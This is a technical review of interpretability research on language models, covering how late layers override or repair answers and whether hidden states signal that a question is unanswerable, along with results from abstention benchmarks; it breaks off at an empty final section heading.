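A model sometimes fails on one phrasing of a question and succeeds on another, even when the only difference is "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Researchers can use these pairs to run a test without pushing the model's activations along the right token's unembedding row. Ruscio and Thompson copied parts of the computation at the answer position from the successful phrasing into the failing one. For comparison, they also copied these parts from a successful phrasing of an unrelated question.

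The table shows how often the right first token won after the researchers copied only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) outputs, or only the attention outputs, in the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Pairs | MLPs, same question | MLPs, other question | Attention, same question | Attention, other question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 64% | 9% | 24% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 32% |
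| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 61% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22 | 59% | 5% | 32% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 56% | 0% | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25 | 84% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 62% | 6% | 35% | 32% |

The late MLPs carry support for the particular answer, since copying their outputs from another question almost never helped. The results for late attention are less consistent. In the Llama and Mistral models, attention outputs from an unrelated question worked nearly as well as those from the same question, so the copied outputs cannot have been supplying the answer. Replacing the original attention outputs may have helped only by removing something that favoured the rival answer.

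These results do not show that the late MLPs store the fact, because their outputs in the successful run depend on what earlier layers, including earlier attention, had already brought to the answer position. Copying an equally large band of middle layers recovered 39 to 74% of first tokens. In several models, copying components scattered across all depths did about as well as copying every late one. Copying the hidden state from the layer where the answer was clearest under the logit lens worked about as well as copying it from another layer in the same range.

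That dependence on earlier layers may reconcile the findings with an older account. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) traced one type of error to lower-layer MLPs that gathered too little information about the subject, and another to upper-layer attention heads that failed to extract the right answer. If attention brings the wrong information to the answer position, the MLPs after it will support the wrong token, and copying in better MLP outputs can hide the earlier fault.

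Phrasing also matters in much larger models, although researchers can study these only through their outputs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall 25 to 33% of them. The problem was worst for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the order in which the source named the two things the fact connects.

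The definitions widen that gap because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks for a fact to count as encoded, but had to answer all four versions of a question to count as knowing it. The passage may also contain clues that help a model guess. Even so, when the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, so many of the failures were not due to missing knowledge. Without the models' hidden states, we cannot tell whether those answers lost by a small selection margin or had almost no support at the output.

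## Do late layers override right answers or repair wrong ones?

Late layers do both, and which they do seems to depend more on the task than on the model. In experiments on counting and on misleading examples, some late components pushed the output towards a wrong answer. In experiments on negation and on who did what to whom, the middle layers favoured a wrong answer and later layers corrected it. Both sets of results are weaker than they first look, partly because the counting experiments tested for late changes on questions the model got wrong, while the second set used questions it nearly always got right.

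### Two opposite remedies from 2023

If late layers override right answers, taking the answer from an earlier layer should help. If late layers supply the facts, subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final prediction should help. Researchers proposed both methods within a few months of each other.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples before each question. The labels were either correct or consistently wrong, such as "sport" for every vegetable. The researchers used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong labels until layer 13 or 14. After that, it rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones, a fall they call overthinking.

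They also switched off the late layers. The table gives average accuracy over 14 classification tasks, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

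Only GPT-J shows a large effect here. Much of it comes from late attention heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Switching off five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average, while switching off five random heads barely narrowed it. It's debatable whether this counts as an error, since the examples consistently give the wrong label and the model is following them.

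Overthinking also appears in other settings, but perhaps less in large models. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied models whose users insist on something false, and used the logit lens to track a difference score through the layers of three models. In Gemma-2-2B, the score peaked in the middle layers at 127% above its final value, but in Llama-3.1-70B it did not peak above its final value.

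Late overrides also don't seem to explain most ordinary errors. If they did, models would usually settle on their wrong answers much later than on their right ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested this with the tuned lens on five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models. The models tended to settle on wrong answers later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

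The opposite remedy is DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the premise that later layers add factual knowledge to a prediction that was at first merely plausible. At each step, their method picks the earlier layer M whose output distribution differs most from that of the final layer N. It then scores each token x by

F(x) = ln q_N(x) − ln q_M(x)

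where q is the probability that the logit lens gives at that layer. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability are excluded.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.35. Ordinary decoding outputs "Seattle". DoLa subtracts the early layer's log-probability from the final layer's, which scores "Seattle" at ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.12 and "Olympia" at ln(0.35/0.10) ≈ 1.25, so it outputs "Olympia". If the early layer had been right and the late layers wrong, the same subtraction would have pushed the model further toward the wrong answer.

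DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA. The gains have not carried over to most later models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and also found that the original multiple-choice scores had been calculated without a softmax that should have been applied. On one TruthfulQA measure, LLaMA 7B scored 0.41 without DoLa and originally 0.64 with it. Restoring the softmax lowered the DoLa score to 0.52, which removed about half the gain.

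Pythia 6.9B also improved on TruthfulQA. DoLa lowered accuracy at picking the single right answer in three of the other eight models, including a drop from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B, and left it unchanged in five. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that subtracting an earlier layer's predictions helps little because the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer in the models they plotted.

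Researchers still use DoLa as a baseline. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's subtraction but uses attention patterns to choose the earlier layer, and reports results at least as good as DoLa's.

### Do late components suppress the right count?

Counting letters is a convenient test because the right answer is certain and models are bad at it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

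Linear probes recovered the count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the answer position, so some of the information was lost before reaching it. Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to find which late components reduce support for the right answer. The table gives their estimates of how much each component lowers the right answer's probability.

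| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, multilayer perceptron | 4% | negligible |
| Final layer, attention | 9% | 0.2% |
| Final layer, multilayer perceptron | 8% | 7.5% |

These figures don't quite measure what "suppression" suggests. The underlying score is a gap:

gap = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

If a component raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the right one at 0.2, the gap grows by 0.2 even though the right answer's probability hasn't changed. Datta and colleagues also report that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%. If that means percentage points, and the layer widens the gap by only 17 points, the right answer must have gained about 13 points as well, so the layer would not be suppressing it.

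Their patching experiment gives only partial support. Copying in one attention head's output from a prompt that Qwen handled correctly made its answer worse by 10 to 15% on their restoration scale. They place this head in the final layer, which they number 32, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested models on an even simpler task. The prompt repeats "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks for the count. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answer correctly.

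In the three models that fail, a linear probe still explains 95 to 99.7% of the variation in the count at the layers where the wrong answer takes over. But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe could be detecting the prompt's length instead. In Llama-3.2-1B the probe works from the first layer onwards, which makes that explanation more plausible.

Venkatesh traced the wrong number to a multilayer perceptron 85 to 93% of the way through the network. The next table shows which number had the highest logit just before and after that perceptron.

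| Model | Before | After | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The right answer, "10", was the leading number only in Llama-3.2-3B, and that may be a coincidence, because "10" also led when the list had 11 or 12 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the component replaced one wrong number with another. Qwen splits "10" into two tokens, so the lens could not have shown it as the leading number.

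Removing the component doesn't change Llama-3.2-1B's answer of 8 for ten words. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, replacing the component's output with its average on lists of different words changed the answers for 10, 11 and 12 words from 14 to 11, 11 and 13. These are much closer to the true counts, so the late component in this model seems to block information that could otherwise reach the output. But when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words, Llama-3.2-3B counts correctly and the same component pushes towards the right answer.

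### Evidence that late layers repair wrong answers

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked at questions that models answer correctly and found traces of the wrong answer in their middle layers. The main test has 278 minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two contexts, a and b, that differ only in a word or value that reverses the right answer, such as "not". The same two answer tokens, t₁ and t₂, are candidates in both. At each layer ℓ, Deng uses the logit lens to compute a margin for each context x, then subtracts one margin from the other:

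margin_x(ℓ) = logit_ℓ(t₁) − logit_ℓ(t₂)

DiD(ℓ) = margin_a(ℓ) − margin_b(ℓ)

DiD stands for difference-in-differences. Suppose a door is open in context a and not open in context b, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether someone can walk through. At a middle layer, the margin for "yes" is 0.5 in a and 0.9 in b, so the DiD is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. At the final layer, the margins are 3 and −2, so the DiD is 5. A general preference for "yes" would raise both margins equally, so it would not change the DiD.

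The middle layer in this example has the relation backwards, since it favours "yes" more when the door isn't open. Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the depth the wrong-dip, which is 0.4 here if no other layer goes lower. The middle layer favours "yes" in both contexts, which is right for a, so a dip doesn't mean the model would have answered both questions wrongly at that layer. Because the dip is taken from the worst of many layers, random movement around zero would produce a small one. Differences between dips are therefore more informative than the existence of a dip.

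To test whether late layers do the repairing, Deng scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, in the extreme case to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The answers that changed were concentrated among pairs with large dips in the intact model. Answers changed for 11.0% of the third of pairs with the largest dips and for none of the third with the smallest. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%.

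The contrast was larger for role binding, a second set of 200 pairs about who did what to whom. In Qwen2.5-7B, 29.3% of the large-dip pairs changed, compared with 3.4% of the small-dip pairs.

Deng also tested quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely throughout the network. The final margin predicted which answers quantisation would change, with correlations of about −0.30 to −0.35, while the dip predicted them poorly, at 0.06 to 0.12. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that large-dip pairs are close calls, which any damage could change. If a large dip only meant a small final margin, it should have predicted the changes from quantisation too.

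However, much of the repair happens soon after the network's midpoint. On role binding, the last layer whose answer differed from the output was, on average, 53 to 64% of the way through the network. The last layers matter for a minority of pairs: even among the large-dip role-binding pairs, about 70% kept their answer without the last 15% of the layers.

### Does the model family matter?

Deng compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions using Patchscopes, a form of activation patching. The method copies a middle-layer hidden state into a neutral prompt and measures how far the state pushes the model towards the wrong token. A positive number in the table means the dip was larger after instruction tuning.

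| Model | Change in dip after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 (not significant) |

All these models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so the difference was not visible in their outputs. Deng attributes the difference to how each developer trained its models, and supports this with a fine-tuning experiment showing that the dip can change greatly within a single architecture. Deng trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways, and both versions reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the dip from 0.129 to 0.360, while adding a penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers lowered it to 0.043.

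The size of the dip depends on the task at least as much as on the model. Llama-3-8B's dip was 0.05 on negation and 0.29 on role binding, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.16 on negation.

### Why the logit lens can mislead

For Llama, the logit lens measured a dip of 0.72 and Patchscopes measured 0.023, about thirty times smaller. The two methods may not share a scale, so the ratio alone proves little. Their disagreement about which model has the larger dip is more worrying. On one set of 142 held-out pairs, the lens measured a dip of 0.487 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.716 for Llama-3-8B, while Patchscopes measured 0.129 for Qwen and 0.049 for Llama. A researcher using only the lens would have concluded that Llama relies more on late repair than Qwen does.

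A likely cause is that middle-layer states aren't always in a format the unembedding can decode correctly. If this mismatch is larger in one model family, its middle-layer answers will look worse even when the states contain the right information. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in early layers, where the logit lens, unlike the tuned lens, mostly ranks rare tokens first.

The tuned lens gives inconclusive results for Deng's pairs. The dip shrank with a lens trained on similar sentences and returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to undo the effect it was supposed to measure, but that lens might also have been the more accurate one for those sentences.

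Li and colleagues are more positive about the logit lens. In their reasoning tests, it agreed with a tuned lens at least 99.2% of the time on whether a state favoured the right answer, but with Patchscopes only about 75% of the time. In the middle layers, whenever the two disagreed, Patchscopes found the right answer and the logit lens missed it. Such errors would exaggerate a wrong-dip.

Patchscopes also appears to distort its readings. In the final layers, it agreed with the logit lens on only 74.7% of steps, although the logit lens at the final layer matches the model's actual output more than 99% of the time. Placing a hidden state in a new prompt evidently changes what the model does with it, so 0.023 may not be the true size of Llama's dip either.

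Although the lens is biased between model families, it seems useful for comparing questions within one model. When Deng removed whole late layers from Llama-3-8B, the pairs whose answers changed had an average dip of 1.94 in the intact model, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Dips that large must come from the lens, because Patchscopes gives Llama values close to zero on these pairs.

### Letters, full phrases and free text

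The method a researcher uses to collect answers can itself cause failures. Deng wrote 96 pairs of short everyday scenarios with two options each and tried three methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the free-text method, the model writes a reply and a program extracts A or B from it. The letter method compares the logits of the two option letters. The full-phrase method compares the total log-probability of each option's wording.

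| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 68.8% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy, full phrases | 71.9% | 85.4% |
| Average dip, letters | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Average dip, full phrases | 1.15 | 0.98 |

Llama apparently represented many correct answers that it failed to give in free text. But part of the improvement may come from easier scoring. The phrase method also subtracts one context's scores from the other's, so a pair can count as correct even if the model ranks the same phrase higher in both contexts.

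The effect of removing the last layers' contribution also depends on the method Deng uses. With full phrases in Qwen2.5-7B, 48% of the large-dip pairs changed, compared with none of the small-dip pairs. With free text, the rates were 50% and 36% in one test, a difference that could be due to chance. With letters, the failures were concentrated among pairs with small phrase dips, so they probably come from weak symbol binding (the link between an option and its letter) rather than the loss of a late repair.

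In a second set of 96 scenarios, the same damage changed up to 100% of the answers the model had to write, but only 3 to 39% of the answers scored by phrase. A late component that looks essential for correctness may only be needed to produce the answer in the required form.

### What decides between overriding and repair?

Model family can't be the main factor, because the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, shows signs of late suppression when counting letters, no override when counting repeated words, and late repair on negation. These studies differ somewhat in whether they use the base or instruction-tuned version, but the task is the more obvious explanation for the different results.

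Late layers may do harm in letter counting and in copying false labels because both tasks involve a readily available answer that competes with the right one. In counting, it is a habitual number, and in copying, it is a label that the prompt has repeated many times. A late component that favours the available answer will override right answers when that answer is wrong and repair wrong ones when it is right. Nobody has tested this directly, but the results for GPT-J are consistent with it, since its late layers lower the score by 10 points with false examples and by very little, if anything, with true ones.

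The choice of questions also biases the results. Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens only to wrong answers, so none of the late changes they saw could end in a repair. Deng's models got at least 97% of the pairs right, and the dip measures only movement away from the final answer, so overrides could hardly appear. Someone studying one model on one task could find either pattern, depending on which answers they chose to examine.

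Some wrong answers involve neither overriding nor repair. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that answers questions about sound recordings. When the model relied on the written text and ignored the sound, the wrong answer usually took over early and no later layer revised it. The paper also reports that the model settles how it interprets the sound before the last fifth of its layers. But the researchers patched only the audio tokens, so this result may show when the information leaves those positions rather than when the model settles on an answer.

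A fair comparison would count changes in both directions over all answers, right and wrong. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It counts a fix when a prediction changes from wrong to right between neighbouring layers, and a break when it changes from right to wrong. In the later layers, fixes outnumber breaks. This must be true wherever accuracy rises with depth, so the number of breaks is more informative than the net figure. Doing the same count for ordinary language models would require a measure other than the logit lens, which can make a middle layer look wrong and so could cause a change of format to be counted as a fix.

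## Do hidden states show that a question cannot be answered?

Hidden states do show that a question cannot be answered, but how clearly depends on the questions. On some benchmarks, a linear probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but a classifier given only the words of the questions also does well. On real users' questions that rest on false assumptions, where the wording reveals less about whether a question can be answered, probes reach an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.78. Models also often answer questions that a probe on their hidden states marks as unanswerable.

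"No answer" can mean three things in this research. Some older models have a reserved output for "no answer", which they must score for every question. A hidden state can also contain information that a question is unanswerable, which a researcher needs a probe to detect. Finally, a model can write an abstention, such as "The passage does not say". A model that writes text may not abstain even when its hidden state contains this information.

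### A reserved output for "no answer"

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that processes its whole input at once and doesn't generate text. A version fine-tuned to answer questions about passages predicts which tokens start and end the answer. Every input begins with a special classification token, CLS. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct output is CLS, as Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020) note in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*.

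Fine-tuning gives the model a start vector S and an end vector E. If C is the final hidden state at CLS and T_i the one at passage token i, the two competing scores are

null score = S · C + E · C

span score = the highest value of S · T_i + E · T_j, with i ≤ j

The model answers only if the span score exceeds the null score plus a threshold τ, which researchers choose on held-out questions.

Suppose the passage gives the Colosseum's capacity as 50,000 people, and the question is what a ticket costs today. Let S = (2, 1), E = (1, 2) and C = (1, 1), so the null score is 3 + 3 = 6. The best span is "50,000", treated here as one token with the hidden state (1.5, 1), and it scores 4 + 3.5 = 7.5. With a threshold of 0, the model answers "50,000". With a threshold of 2, the span would have to score more than 8, so the model returns no answer.

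An ordinary generative model has no such slot. To abstain, it has to write words, and the first word must compete with every other way of starting a reply. Models can also abstain without saying they don't know. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can look up documents, reports that they sometimes deny the question's premise instead. Such denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models looked nothing up, so a researcher who counted only replies like "I don't know" would miss many abstentions.

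### The first evidence from overconfident models

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that generative models can represent that a question is unanswerable even while they make up an answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three sets of questions about passages: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

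The F1 score for abstention combines precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained). With an ordinary prompt, the models' F1 was between 6 and 46. Telling them that they could decline raised it to between 54 and 92, but lowered their scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average.

Even without that hint, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token reached an F1 of 75.5 to 90.4. The same kind of probe on that token's initial embedding scored 15 to 48. This is a weak baseline because the embedding contains no information about the passage, so the comparison can't rule out that the first probe relied on simple cues, such as how many words the question and passage share. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well, which is better evidence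 that the hidden state shows whether a question can be answered.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 used this information by erasing everything about answerability that a linear probe could read from the last layer as the model began its reply. On SQuAD, the F1 for abstention fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so some of the drop in abstention F1 may be due to general damage to the model.

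### A direction chosen by its effect on abstention

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction that would work across datasets. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose passages don't appear on the web. Their candidate directions were the differences between the average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions, taken at every layer and every token position after the user's message.

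To choose one, they added each candidate to the hidden states on separate validation questions and measured how likely the model became to begin its answer with "un". The prompt had told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and "un" is that word's first token. The score is

ψ = average of ln(p_un / (1 − p_un))

If a direction raises p_un from 0.1 to 0.5 on every question, ψ rises from −2.2 to 0. The highest-scoring directions came from layers near the middle of the network. Lavi and colleagues classify a new question by projecting its hidden state onto the chosen direction and comparing the result with a threshold.

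The selection method favors any direction that makes the model write "unanswerable", even when an answer is available. At the strongest setting, adding the chosen direction made the models abstain on 95% of answerable questions, almost as often as on unanswerable ones. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to abstain.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. "Transferred" scores are averages over directions or classifiers fitted on the other three datasets.

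| Test set | Prompt allowing abstention | Classifier, same dataset | Direction, same dataset | Classifier, transferred | Direction, transferred | Direction, transferred, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.9 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 81.9 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 70.7 | 82.6 | 91.5 |
| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 76.5 |

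A trained classifier does slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but the direction transfers better to every other dataset except MuSiQue. Most of the direction's losses come from the threshold. The MuSiQue direction scored 51.0 on SQuAD with its original threshold and 82.5 with one fitted on SQuAD, about the same as SQuAD's own direction. The last column gives the direction an advantage, though, because the classifier didn't get a new threshold, which might have raised its scores too.

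The direction beats a prompt telling the model that it may abstain in some models but not in others. In Gemma, the prompt scored 80.3 on SQuAD, 80.8 on Natural Questions and 79.2 on MuSiQue, compared with 77.6, 79.4 and 74.3 for transferred directions with new thresholds. The direction scored much higher only on RepLiQA, with 85.4 against the prompt's 62.3.

Some of the remaining errors aren't the direction's fault. When Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified examples by hand, 26 had the wrong label.

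They also tested the directions on two datasets without passages. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no agreed answer, such as philosophical questions. CREPE contains online forum questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. With new thresholds, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on CREPE.

### Models that answer anyway

In a 2026 experiment with SelfAware, a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27% of the answerable ones, so it was no more likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable. Some of its abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, since a question can have an answer that the model hasn't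 learned.

The unanswerable questions that Llama answered weren't borderline cases either. Along the average difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, they lay slightly further on the unanswerable side than those on which it abstained. The 24.4% figure is uncertain because a 3-billion-parameter model judged which replies were abstentions, and a thoughtful discussion of a question with no agreed answer could be classed as either an answer or an abstention.

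Reasoning models have more chances to notice that something is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of them unsolvable maths problems, for example with a condition missing, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so for 16.9% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) to 54.2% (Qwen3-14B) of the problems.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B often failed to abstain without inventing an answer. In 55.3% of its responses, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, while in 27.8% it made up the missing information.

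Probes on the hidden states became more accurate as the reasoning went on, mostly passing 80% by the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it. By the end, though, the model may have written that information is missing, and the probe could be detecting that remark. When interrupted, the models could also often explain why a problem was unsolvable, but the request for an explanation had already revealed that it was.

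Probing before the reasoning starts avoids the first difficulty. Li and Gu (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B in *AbstentionOPSD*. One of their problems is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call without the rate for the first minutes. In nearly four fifths of unanswerable cases, the model's reasoning included an explicit statement that something was missing or inconsistent. Even so, 42.7% of those responses ended in an unsupported answer.

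They then trained the model for ten steps on the payphone problem alone. To do this, they gave a frozen copy of the model an added instruction to abstain when a question was unanswerable. The model being trained didn't see that instruction, but learned to match the copy's token probabilities on reasoning it had written itself.

| Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of the answerability probe | 0.957 | 0.955 |
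| Answered despite stating the problem | 42.7% | 4.5% |
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 90.6% | 87.1% |

The probe was fitted on the original model and stayed the same throughout. Training on a version of the payphone problem that supplied the missing rate left abstention at 45.8%, so the gain depended on the rate being missing.

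This is the best evidence that behaviour can change while the internal sign stays the same. But the trained model might abstain because of the gap it has just described in writing, rather than because of what the probe detects.

### How often do current models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is still the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Across 20 models, abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. In the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention.

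Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. More reasoning tokens improved their accuracy but generally didn't improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention.

Those models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. More recent papers mostly use the benchmark to test new training methods. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for example, uses 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts. On three subsets, covering maths, history and graduate-level science, Li and Gu's Qwen3-4B handled 63.0% of questions correctly before the ten training steps and 83.3% after them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain could match or beat much larger ones, and that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently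 better.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares the newest commercial models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in just two of eight models. Abstention therefore depended much more on a model's general caution than on whether a right answer was available.

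Prompts can have the same effect. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an unanswerable example to the prompt caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. The models had previously done almost as well on those questions (an average F1 of 0.70) as on the ones they still answered (0.75), so abstaining more often does not necessarily mean that a model is better at choosing when to abstain.

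### Do probes just detect unusual questions?

A probe trained on unanswerable questions may have learned to detect something simpler than unanswerability, such as an odd topic or a date. Kazei warns that if a benchmark combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can succeed by detecting a year such as 2025.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) reports the most thorough test, on five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It compares the datasets SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones, and CREPE, where both kinds come from the same Reddit forum. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions or false assumptions.

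| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Trained classifier on output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

A direction calculated from group averages did a little better on CREPE, at 0.74 to 0.78. Much of the near-perfect result on SelfAware therefore reflects the type of question, and so does much of the 97.4% result for Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark. The type of question might also explain why the questions that Llama answered lay furthest on the unanswerable side, if the most typical philosophical questions are also the ones a chat model most readily discusses.

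Something remains after this correction. Probes trained on SelfAware still reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, despite the very different questions. The signal also isn't just low confidence or a forecast of error. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

| Question | Output confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
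| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Output confidence separates correct answers from the rest but hardly distinguishes wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe groups wrong answers with correct ones. Wagner found the same grouping after leaving wrongly answered questions out of the probe's training data, so the training labels did not cause it.

Probes tested on CREPE may be detecting implausibility rather than unanswerability, because a false assumption is often an implausible claim made of ordinary words. A word-based classifier would miss that implausibility. Another test, with questions about invented countries, has the same weakness, since those questions are unanswerable but also contain unfamiliar names. A more direct check would compare the probe with the probability that the model assigns to the question's text.

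The evidence against the simpler reading is stronger when missing information is the only real difference between the answerable and unanswerable questions. Li and Gu's probe worked about as well on pairs of maths problems that differed only in whether a necessary fact was present. Many of the unanswerable items from Natural Questions are ordinary search queries paired with the wrong paragraph, so the questions themselves are not odd. A probe could still be detecting a poor match between question and passage, but that is much closer to what "unanswerable" means in this setting.

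Even the moderate signal on CREPE can help decide when to prompt a model to point out false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false assumption when Wagner only asked it to answer. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of sound questions. Limiting that prompt to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most likely to contain a false assumption reduced these rates to 42% and 14%, compared with 26% and 20% for a random 35%.

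## What happens in the network when a model declines to answer?

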